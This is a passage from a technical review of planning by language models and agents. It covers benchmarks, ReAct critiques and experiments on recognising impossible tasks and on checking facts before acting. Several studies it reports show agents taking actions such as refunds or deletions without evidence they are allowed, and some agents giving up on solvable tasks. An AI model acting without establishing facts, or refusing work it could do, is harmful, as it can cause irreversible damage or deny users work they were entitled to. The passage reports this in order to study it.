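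Renaming Blocksworld again won't decide between these accounts, because models can now recognize it under new names. A better test would use domains invented after a model's training has ended, with rules unlike those of any published puzzle. The closest existing data come from the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified, but all four have been public since the 2023 competition at the latest.

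## Judging which actions are possible and which goals are reachable

When a validator rejects a plan, it reports which step failed but not what the model misjudged. Any plan depends on both local and global judgements. Local judgements are about whether an action is possible now and what it will change. Global judgements are about whether any sequence of actions still leads to the goal, and what all such sequences have in common.

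In the database example, suppose the agent has just run `copy`, so the original and an unchecked copy both exist. The local question about `delete` is easy, because its precondition holds and it will remove only the original. Globally, though, running it now makes the goal unreachable, because `check` requires the original and no tool can restore it. Every valid plan must pass through the state in which the original and a checked copy both exist. An agent could predict the effect of every call correctly and still end up with a copy it can't verify.

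### Why the global question is harder

A program can determine which actions are possible now by comparing each action's preconditions with the current facts. The work grows with the number of actions times the number of facts. Whether a goal is reachable may depend on states many steps away, and each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so thirty facts allow more than a billion.

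In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when every fact is either true or false and every action is fully predictable. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as any problem in that class, so a fast method for all planning tasks would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. No such method is known. Kokel et al. note that some narrower questions are also PSPACE-hard, such as whether a particular action can ever become possible.

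*Planning in Strawberry Fields* contrasts planning with scheduling, which mainly means allocating resources and is only NP-hard. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to a typical scheduling problem, but a plan may be too long to check quickly. For example, the description of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 40 disks fits on a page, but its shortest solution has more than a trillion moves.

Bylander's result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular task is hard. For example, it is obvious whether a Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution, however many disks it has. Kokel et al. observe that modern planners can often find whole collections of optimal plans quickly. Bylander's result also applies equally to classical planners, so it isn't an argument against language models in particular.

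Planners also have quick tests that settle many cases. One assumes that actions never make a fact false. Any fact that is unreachable under this assumption is also unreachable in the actual problem. After a premature deletion, the test immediately shows that `check` can never run. But it misses some impossible goals, such as having block A on block B and block B on block A. Under the assumption, a block still counts as lying on the table after the planner has stacked it elsewhere, so the test does not rule the goal out.

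### Eight questions about a planning task

*ACPBench Hard*, a benchmark by Kokel et al., divides planning into eight subtasks and asks ten questions about each subtask in each of 13 domains, 1,040 in all. The model has to produce its own answers, whereas the benchmark's predecessor, *ACPBench* (2024), used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Programs grade the answers. For example, if a model answers that some fact can never become true, the grading program can run a planner with that fact as the goal and mark the answer wrong if the planner finds a way to reach it.

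| Subtask | Question | Answer in the database example | o1-preview's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | At the start: `copy` and `delete` | 44% |
| Progression | Which facts does this action change? | For `delete`: the original is gone | 89% |
| Validation | Which step of this plan fails first? | In copy, delete, check: the third | 26% |
| Justification | Which steps are unnecessary? | In copy, copy, check, delete: one `copy` | 46% |
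| Next action | Which action brings the goal nearer? | At the start: `copy` | 80% |
| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | After a premature deletion: the copy is checked | 66% |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | After a premature deletion: `check` | 12% |
| Landmarks | Which fact, outside the start and the goal, must hold at some point in every plan? | None, since all three facts belong to the start or the goal | 56% |

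These scores don't match how hard the tasks are for a program. Applicability is trivial to compute, but o1-preview did worse on it than on reachability, partly because an answer had to list every possible action and no others. Most of its wrong answers in validation were off by one step. Kokel et al. limited most models to 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a model that reasons at length. DeepSeek-R1's 5% on applicability may reflect that limit more than a lack of ability.

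Action reachability was the hardest subtask for almost every model, and no model scored above 13%. The correct answers were often simple. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "none" and four were that a block can't be put on top of itself or taken off itself.

### Evidence for two separate abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the questions draw on different abilities, since uneven scores could mean only that some questions are harder than others. They gave the 1,040 questions to three families of open models, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The models answered directly, after writing out their reasoning, and as agents that could keep notes in files.

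The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, the chance that test-taker *i* answers question *j* correctly is

p = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

where θ is the ability, b is the difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The version that fitted best has two abilities and two difficulties, and multiplies the chances:

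p = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

Under this formula, a model needs both abilities to answer a question. If it has a 95% chance of managing the local part and a 10% chance of managing the global part, its overall chance is 9.5%, and perfect local ability would raise that only to 10%. If the abilities were added before σ was applied, the same two numbers would give 68%. A product makes sense for planning because being very good at one part doesn't replace the other. To see that a premature deletion blocks the goal, a model has to know what `check` requires and also consider which states are still ahead.

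The product predicted held-out answers modestly better than a single ability did, raising accuracy from 84.7% to 86.1%, and it scored better on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The additive version hardly improved on a single ability, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. But their additive formula gives both abilities the same weight on every question, and the sum of two abilities is itself a single number, so it was bound to behave much like the one-ability model. The comparison is therefore better evidence for two abilities than for multiplying them. A fairer test would let the additive model's weights differ between questions.

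Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning and the second structural enumeration. Operational reasoning matters most for applicability, progression and validation, while structural enumeration matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks. This division is close to the one between local and global questions, although applicability was difficult in both respects, presumably because it requires a complete list.

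Larger model size and written reasoning improved local ability but hardly affected global ability. In a regression across the models, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was 4.34 for local ability and 0.07 for global ability. Written reasoning raised the local estimate by 1.81 and lowered the global one by 0.39.

Large models may still have done better on global questions. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B answered 57% of the reachability questions correctly, about twice the average reported in the study's comparison of answer formats. Such gains can be attributed to local ability in the statistical model, because global questions also require it. Action reachability questions, however, were so hard for every model that they could reveal little about improvement.

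The models still made many mistakes when they had a place to keep track of their search. As agents, they had files for states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers, which is roughly what a search algorithm keeps track of. On 800 of the questions, Qwen3.5 27B scored 48% when it answered directly, 54% as an agent and 62% with ordinary written reasoning. On the quarter of the questions that were hardest for the global ability, the agent scored 1%. In one attempt from an earlier run, the model had to name an action that could never become possible, and named a flight the plane could have made immediately. Its notes correctly recorded that planes fly only between airports, but it had mistaken one of the airports for an ordinary location.

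Huang and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the models' internal activations as input, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. Its average accuracy was 0.66, against 0.50 for the models' own verdicts on the same answers, so the activations contained some information that the verdicts didn't reflect. The probe did best on progression, at 0.88. Its accuracy was only about 0.58 on landmarks and action reachability, which suggests that the models often hadn't computed the answer at all. The probe was trained on labelled examples, so its score doesn't show how accurate the models could have been with a better prompt.

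Another experiment gave Qwen3.5 27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, which raised its reachability score from 55% to 70%. A partial list lowered the score to 37%, perhaps because the model treated facts missing from the list as unreachable. An agent that has inspected only part of its environment could make the same mistake. The complete list didn't help with landmarks and helped only slightly with action reachability, so listing the facts can't be the only difficulty.

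Huang and colleagues tested no frontier models, and they acknowledge that global ability might appear at larger scale. The competition tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used don't settle whether it does, because frontier models did best in repetitive domains, where local accuracy helps a lot, and did worse than a classical planner in Sokoban, where one bad push can make the goal unreachable.

### Recognising impossible tasks

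The global question of whether a goal is reachable matters most in practice when the answer is no. An agent that can't tell when a goal is out of reach will keep trying, at its user's expense. Sometimes the user wants the goal to be unreachable. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of network security, where an analyst may need to establish that no sequence of steps would let an attacker in.

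In September 2024, researchers made 100 Blocksworld tasks unsolvable by adding one more requirement about which block sits on which. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly identified 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full, impossible plan for the other 54. When random strings replaced the names, it identified 16% of the unsolvable tasks and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had almost never labelled any task impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that older models without long reasoning identified only 8.9% of unsolvable tasks.

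*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) tested the same judgement in agents that were acting. The agents had to craft items in a simulation of the game Minecraft, and in some tasks the researchers had removed a key material. The agents could give up with an action called `impossible`. The researchers scored its use with F1, which is high only if an agent catches most impossible tasks and raises few false alarms. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.71 when it could look up recipes and 0.45 when it could not. An agent that gave up on every task would have scored about 0.29, because 20 of the 117 test tasks were impossible. Without the recipes, a model may not know which materials are essential, so the lower score partly reflects missing knowledge. With recipes available, the option of giving up also reduced the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on solvable tasks from 22% to 12%.

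Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 100 tool-use tasks in four ways to produce 400 that a model should decline. GPT-5 declined 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints and 75% of those that lacked a necessary tool, but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16% of the tasks that lacked a necessary tool. Yet both models scored about 77% at choosing the next steps in a partly completed task. This fits the idea that choosing the next steps and judging whether a whole task is possible are separate abilities, although a model's willingness to decline also depends on how its developers trained it.

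Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, studied missing tools on a larger scale. They identified the tools that three strong models had all used to complete a task, then removed them to create 1,036 impossible tasks. Human reviewers confirmed that about 95% of a sample were impossible. Before starting a task, each model had to judge whether it could do it. GPT-5.5 did best, wrongly going ahead on 23.5% of the tasks, and Qwen3.5 9B did worst, at 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks but went ahead on 54.6% of the impossible ones. Size had no consistent effect. The largest Qwen3.5 model made the fewest errors in its family, but in the Llama 3.1 family the error rate was 29 percentage points higher for the 405B model than for the 70B model.

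It isn't clear how often the models failed after deciding to go ahead. Cheng and colleagues also count the impossible tasks that each model completed correctly, and for all nine models this count equals the number of tasks on which the model went ahead, which would mean that every attempt succeeded. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks, because in 91 of 100 cases they inspected the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. But they also report how many tokens failed attempts used, so one set of figures is probably mislabelled.

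Qwen3.5 122B went ahead on 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone. With a separate planning stage, in which it only broke the task down and listed the capabilities needed while another model made the calls, the rate fell to between 2.6% and 4.1%. But this measure counts only impossible tasks, so a system that refused every task would get the best possible score. A missing tool is also the easiest kind of impossibility to detect, because the agent can compare what the task needs with the tools it has. After a premature deletion in the database example, all three tools are still available, and the agent has to work through their preconditions to find that it can't reach the goal.

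## Choosing one tool call at a time

In most of the tests so far, the model is given a clear question, such as a request for a complete plan or for an action that can never become possible. An agent in a loop has only a transcript and a list of tools, and it has to produce the next call. Suppose `copy` has just returned without an error in the database job. The agent could now run `check`, run `delete` or tell the user that the job is done. To choose well, it needs the same judgements about preconditions and reachable goals that the tests required, but nothing in the program makes it form them first. The usual remedy is to have the model write out its reasoning before it acts, which owes much to a method called ReAct.

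### Thought, action and observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from an ordinary policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which chooses the next action aₜ given the context cₜ, the record of all observations and actions so far. It then expands the agent's choices from A, the set of actions that the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. The paper calls a text from L a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment or produce an observation, but it is added to the context, so every later choice can depend on it.

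A full cycle is a thought, an action and an observation. In the database job, the thought might be that nobody has compared the copy with the original yet, the action would be a call to `check`, and the observation would be a match or a mismatch. The next thought would start from that result. Yao and colleagues wanted the model to use its thoughts to break the goal into subgoals, track which were finished, apply common knowledge (a desk lamp is probably on a desk) and revise the plan after a surprise.

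Their main tests involved no training. They prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, with a few worked examples in which people had written down their thoughts between actions. The model then continued a new task in the same format. For comparison, they deleted the thoughts from the same examples, so that the prompt showed only actions and their results.

One test environment, ALFWorld, is a text game where the agent has to find household objects and then clean, heat or move them. On 134 new games, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% and the best acting-only prompt 45%. When the thoughts could only restate the situation and what remained to be done, the best prompt solved 53%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, ReAct succeeded on 40% of requests and acting alone on 30.1%. Thoughts helped less in answering questions with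 a Wikipedia search tool. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% that the same model reached by reasoning without search.

Yao and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps a model form, track and update action plans. They also described ReAct as robust to the choice of examples, because their worst ReAct prompt in ALFWorld (48%) still beat the best acting-only prompt. But the size of its advantage apparently depended on the examples. The best ReAct prompt beat the best acting-only prompt by 26 points overall. If the examples had been chosen separately for each of the six types of household task, the average scores would have been 75% with ReAct and 64% for acting alone, a gap of about 11 points.

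### How much the examples contributed

Kambhampati's group suspected that the worked examples in the prompt accounted for most of ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) changed only those examples and kept the ALFWorld tasks and the simulator the same. The final version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop and a prompt without thoughts.

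They varied the position of the thoughts by moving all the thoughts in an example to its beginning. To vary the content, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a general encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step, or inserted failed actions. To vary how closely the examples resembled the task, they swapped object names for synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or took the examples from a different type of household task. The GPT-3.5 models attempted all 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus attempted 60.

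| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions inserted | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
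| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

*Percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved.*

The GPT models all did better with the thoughts at the start than with thoughts and actions alternating, so the alternation was not the source of their success. GPT-4 did best with no thoughts at all. When both examples in the prompt came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Bhambri and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving a solution from the examples and adapting it slightly. This is Kambhampati's retrieval explanation, except that the model takes the material from its prompt instead of its training.

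The evidence about content doesn't uniformly support that conclusion. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest ReAct agent in the study, solved about 34 of its 60 tasks with real thoughts and 18 with placebo ones, so the content apparently mattered for that agent. Some of the other differences could be due to chance. With 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the published margins are too narrow, apparently because they assume 100 tasks.

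The collapse in the last row may also have a second cause. In the published pairings, a heating task came with examples of putting things away, and a cleaning task came with examples of cooling, so the examples never contained the command the agent needed. Some failures may have happened because the agent didn't know that command. This can't fully explain the collapse of Claude 3 Opus, which had extra instructions on how to write actions.

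A smaller experiment avoids the problem. The examples showed how to put one object in a place, and the task was to put two objects there. Both require the same commands, and the plan for the task is essentially the example carried out twice. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate dropped from 52% to 9%. That drop is hard to explain if the model had understood the example as a method.

On WebShop, every combination of model and prompt scored 8% or less, which left little difference to measure. Yao and colleagues had reported 40%. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their scores were lower because their randomly chosen shopping requests were less similar to the examples. GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the study, solved no ALFWorld tasks with any prompt because it wrote explanations where the simulator accepted only commands. Function calling largely avoids this failure by giving tool calls their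 own structured format.

The critique is a convincing argument against the idea that a prompt format can make a model plan. It applies less directly to current agents, which usually work from tool descriptions instead of worked examples and are often trained to reason before they answer.

### Reasoning before each call in newer models

Some newer models can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights, so experimenters can turn the reasoning off without changing anything else. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this in *Computation, Not Memory* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file in a small file system without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background job toggled one file's lock and named the file, but didn't report whether it was now locked. The agent could always work out which files were locked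 from its transcript by starting with the initial locks and applying each change.

When Qwen3-8B chose commands without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. The ranges reflect how much of the earlier reasoning the experimenters left in the prompt. This hardly mattered for Qwen3-8B in eight-turn episodes, but in sixteen-turn episodes, keeping all the earlier reasoning cut that model's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

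The benefit also depended on what the reasoning said. A row of dots of the same length did not produce it, and neither did an accurate table of all the locks. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on the inserted text even though its own transcript contradicted it. The placebo test found the opposite for most of the older models. Mouseli and Moayedi's result also partly answers the worry that an agent's written reasoning may have nothing to do with its choices, at least for these two models and this task.

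Qwen3-8B sometimes acted on outdated notes. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. The model moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when it worked from the notes without fresh reasoning, and in 21 with fresh reasoning. A database agent could make the same mistake if it noted a successful check and somebody then changed the original.

Keeping track of locks only requires the agent to know the present state and apply a rule to it. The experiment shows that the agent's next call can depend on what it works out in a thought, but it doesn't test whether the agent uses the thought to compare possible futures.

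### Stepping through a simulator

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing one action at a time helps a model plan. It compared Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with and without this method on the same 102 Blocksworld tasks from the planning competition.

They built a simulator that the model operated through tool calls. The model could ask which facts were true and which actions were possible, carry out one action at a time, look back at its past actions, and have a complete plan validated. It could also return to the initial state, so no mistake was final. In the direct version, the model wrote a whole plan at once. If the plan was invalid, the model started again without being told what had gone wrong. Both versions had up to 180 seconds per task.

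Two configurations of the classical planner Fast Downward served as baselines. One stops at the first plan it finds, and the other uses the remaining time to look for shorter plans.

| Method | Tasks solved, out of 102 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, either configuration | 87 (85.3%) | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one action at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |

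The loop solved three more tasks and used about 14.4 million more tokens. Each method had one run per task, so a difference of three could easily be chance. The direct version was also helped by a validator that checked every plan and let the model keep trying. It typically needed two attempts when it succeeded and had made 15 when it failed. So the study compared acting step by step with guessing repeatedly under a reliable checker, and each method solved about as many tasks as the other.

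Göbel and colleagues contrast this with coding agents, which gain much from working in a loop. A compiler error or failing test comes from outside the model and usually shows what is wrong and where. The simulator confirms that an action was possible and shows the new state, but not whether the action brought the goal closer. The model has to assess its own progress, and it sometimes did this badly. The looping version abandoned six tasks as unsolvable, four of which the direct version solved. In the block of ten tasks from 80 to 90, near the harder end of the benchmark, the loop solved 20% and the direct version 50%. Two of the wrongly abandoned tasks account for most of that difference.

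This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because no version of the simulator gave better feedback. The simulator's reports were as objective as a compiler's, but they didn't measure progress. Progress in Blocksworld is hard to judge from the state, because a solver often has to take apart a stack that already looks partly right. Göbel and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each step, which would test the explanation directly.

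They also suspect that the model was recalling solutions. In most difficulty bands, its plans were shorter than those of the planner that optimized for plan length, and they were never shorter on average when the model worked step by step than when it wrote the whole plan at once. But they didn't obfuscate the tasks, so recall remains a guess. We can also infer little about larger models from these results. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of a set of Blocksworld tasks that the researchers had chosen to strain classical planners, so a loop could not have raised its score. Fast Downward solved 13 of them within five minutes.

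### Agents that could have planned first

In the simulator, the model could reset the world after a mistake. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues instead ended each attempt at the first impossible action. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, and a program checked every action against a hidden PDDL model of the task. Three of the five domains are classics: Blocksworld, Logistics (delivering packages by truck and aeroplane) and Gripper (a robot carrying balls between rooms). The two new ones involve assigning internet traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. The shortest plans range from 2 to 63 actions.

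The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In the offline setting, each model received a full description of the task and wrote a plan, using six different prompting methods. In the online setting, each model had tools for reading the description, checking the current state and acting, and was tested in three agent designs based on ReAct. Each model attempted every task once with each prompting method and each agent design, for a total of 1,200 offline and 600 online episodes.

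The proof described earlier applies here, so the online version is no harder than the offline one. The agent can reveal the whole task with four calls, which return the overview, the list of objects, the catalogue of actions and the current state. It can then plan as it would offline and either carry out the plan or submit the answer that no plan exists. On solvable tasks, the agent was limited to 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. Every plan that succeeded offline would have fitted within that limit.

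The agents nevertheless did worse than the same models did offline.

| Model | Offline, direct answer | Offline, step-by-step reasoning | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 12.5 |

*Percentage of the 40 solvable tasks solved.*

The best result fell from 77.5% offline to 40% online, though this slightly favors the offline side because it compares the best of six prompting methods with the best of three agent designs. ReAct scored between 5 and 17.5 points lower than direct offline answers. But ReAct agents also write reasoning before they act, so offline step-by-step reasoning may be a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, GPT-4o scored 37.5 points lower online. Every model did worse online on either comparison.

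The other two agent designs didn't beat plain ReAct for any model. In one, the agent wrote itself a short lesson after every malformed call. In the other, a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action. The reviewer read the same transcript as the agent and couldn't look at the state. With the reviewer, 66% of episodes ended in an impossible action, compared with 67% for ReAct. It also rejected so many proposals that 15% of episodes ran out of calls. An average online episode cost about 3 cents, compared with less than 1 cent offline.

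### What went wrong in the loop

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report that only 7.3% of the agents' actions came after a fresh check of the current state. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted, it never checked the state, although its instructions advised it to do so when unsure.

This figure alone is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. The ideal agent in the proof looks at the state only once, at the start, so with a ten-step plan it would score 10% on the same measure. Nothing in these tasks changed unless the agent changed it, and every effect was predictable, so an agent that kept accurate track of its own actions had no need to look. The researchers point out that offline planners did better without looking at all, and they suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before having a complete plan.

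The low figure matters because the agents' beliefs about the state were often wrong. Impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. An average episode had 5.8 actions, so roughly one action in eight or nine was impossible. If that rate were the same at every step, an agent would complete a ten-step plan about 30% of the time. Checking the state once before each doubtful action would have exposed many of these mistakes, and the call limit allowed for these checks.

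The rule that one impossible action ends the episode doesn't explain why the agents fell behind, because the offline plans faced the same rule, and between 46% and 64% of those for solvable tasks contained an impossible action. The rule does remove the main advantage of a loop, which is that an agent can read an error message and try something else, so this experiment doesn't show how many of the agents would have recovered.

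The proof shows that a better agent exists and that the environment didn't cause the shortfall. It leaves open whether the model did, because an agent also includes the model's instructions and the software around it. The offline instructions were to write a complete plan, while the online instructions were to write a reasoning step and make one tool call at a time. None of the three agent designs included an instruction to read everything, write a full plan and then carry it out, which is the procedure in the proof. If GPT-4o had come close to 77.5% with that instruction, the problem would be mostly in how ReAct prompts for actions. If it had stayed near 40%, the problem would be that the model fails to follow its own plan.

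The experiment shows that running a model in a loop isn't enough to make it plan. A model that can often write a valid plan when asked may fail to use that ability when asked only for the next call. Success also depended much more on the model than on the agent design. Online success ranged from 5% to 37% across models when averaged over the three designs, but only from 19% to 23% across designs when averaged over the models.

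The systems recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 episodes, the 8.9% mentioned earlier. In one unsolvable task, the only truck in the destination city was missing, and in another the blocks had to form a circular tower. More than half of the offline successes came from a single task in which the robot's grippers could never pick anything up. In 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks, a system wrongly declared the goal impossible only once. The recognition rate was about the same offline (9.2%) and online (8.3%), so sudden endings can't be the main cause of the misses. They may still have prevented some recognition online. Nine in ten of the misses there ended with an impossible action, and an agent that could have continued might have worked out from repeated errors that something was wrong.

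These results come from models that were already old when the study appeared. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models because the prompting methods they tested were meant for models that don't already reason at length. That suits their question, but it excludes the models most likely to close the gap. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before its first call, and it could work out a whole plan in that space. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write long valid plans offline, but neither this study nor the one with Claude Haiku 4.5 can show whether they would keep to such plans in a loop with hidden rules and no second chances.

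### Checking before acting in current models

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on current models. It tests whether an agent establishes the relevant facts before it changes anything. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, the agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that a refund is still allowed and that the amount is right. Reading the record of a different charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match. A program follows the agent's calls and checks which facts the agent had established by the time it acted. The test set has 656 cases from areas such as customer service, finance, healthcare and smart homes.

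Each of the five models ran both in its developer's own agent software and in a shared ReAct loop. The table shows the results with the developers' software. In the first column, the model only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the others, it had to investigate and then take one action itself.

| Model | Correct judgement of a proposed action | Correct investigation and action | Actions taken before the facts were established |
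|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 60.3 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5 | 52.7 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5 | 61.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9 | 58.8 | 37.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7 | 32.1 | 66.9 |

*All figures are percentages. The last column counts only cases in which the agent tried to act.*

Once the agents had established the facts, they nearly always acted correctly, succeeding at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and software, and 100% of the time with Claude Opus 5. Their weakness was deciding when they knew enough. It also appeared in cases where the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, where agents stopped before finishing the investigation between 22% and 63% of the time. For three combinations, Lin and colleagues had the models judge proposed actions and also complete the same cases themselves. The models judged at least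 95% of the actions correctly but completed at most 52% of the cases.

This resembles the gap between offline and online planning, but with much stronger models. Changing the software raised or lowered the scores by a few points, but the pattern remained, so ReAct itself isn't the cause. Ordering several actions wasn't the main difficulty either. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 65.9% of the workflows where some actions depended on the results of others, slightly more than in the cases with a single action. The comparison is rough because the cases were different, but it suggests that these agents have more trouble with sensing than with ordering actions.

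The standard is strict, though. The agents never saw the list of facts that the program required, and an action taken too early could still be the right one. Some failures may therefore come from reasonable disagreement about how much checking a task needs. The formal tasks didn't have this ambiguity, since each action was either possible or not.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues casts some doubt on that reading. In 43 cases, they made one decisive record unavailable and left the task and the tools unchanged. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted in about half of the cases. When the researchers instead changed the record to rule the action out, in a subset of the cases, the agents acted 55 to 70 percentage points less often. So the agents responded to evidence against an action, but they often acted without evidence for it. In the database job, the equivalent would be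 an agent that calls `check`, gets no result because the tool is down, and runs `delete` anyway. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly relied on unstated assumptions when a necessary tool was missing, as did the Gemini models when visual information was missing. GPT-5 was more robust.

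## Why success depends on whether mistakes can be undone

An agent that runs `delete` on a company's customer records while `check` is down has made a bad decision, but the damage depends on whether the records are backed up. Somebody can restore them from last night's backup in a few minutes, but without a backup they are lost. An agent can therefore have a high success rate because it chooses well or because its bad choices can easily be undone.

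### The argument from forgiving environments

Kambhampati makes this argument in *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, a tutorial from the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML. He calls an environment ergodic if an agent has a nonzero chance of getting from any state to any other. In a non-ergodic environment the agent can get stuck, and he writes that planning is most critical there. In an ergodic one, an agent can "blunder on" until it succeeds. A simulator with a reset button also lets an agent keep trying, because an agent that ruins its simulated world gets a new one. The reset hides how dangerous the real world would have been.

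He also applies the point to lists of candidate plans. Suppose a model writes a valid plan 30% of the time. Ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one valid plan, which is useful if somebody can try all ten in a simulator. An agent that must carry out one of them on a real server still has only a 30% chance of choosing a valid plan, unless it can tell which ones are valid.

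Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, used the argument against published results. They argue that several papers found planning abilities only because the steps of their tasks hardly interfered with each other, or because the world was "forgiving and ergodic". Their examples are ReAct and a successor, Reflexion, both tested in the household game ALFWorld, where a robot that puts a mug in the wrong cupboard can take it out again. The game's tasks do have interfering steps, but in their view both methods could largely ignore the interference.

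According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), the game ALFWorld has no irreversible actions, so an agent with a 50-step limit can fail only by running out of steps. *Reflexion* (2023) also let its agent start again. Whenever the agent had received the same response to the same action more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions, it wrote itself a note about what had gone wrong and used it in the next trial. Over several trials, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games.

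But being able to undo mistakes wasn't enough to produce that score. A plain ReAct agent in the same study stopped improving with a hallucination rate of 22%. Yao and colleagues print the record of an agent without written thoughts that picked up a knife and tried to clean it in the sink before going to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent got stuck repeating the same commands. It failed even though it had done nothing irreversible. The environment made success possible, but some difference between the agents must explain why one succeeded and another didn't.

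### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has precise terms for these properties. Its usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which resembles a planning task except that the state an action leads to can depend on chance and each step brings a reward.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard definition: an MDP is ergodic if its states form a single recurrent class under every policy that picks one fixed action for each state. The agent then keeps returning to every state forever, whichever of these policies it follows. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls an MDP communicating if, for every two states s and s′, some policy can lead from s to s′.

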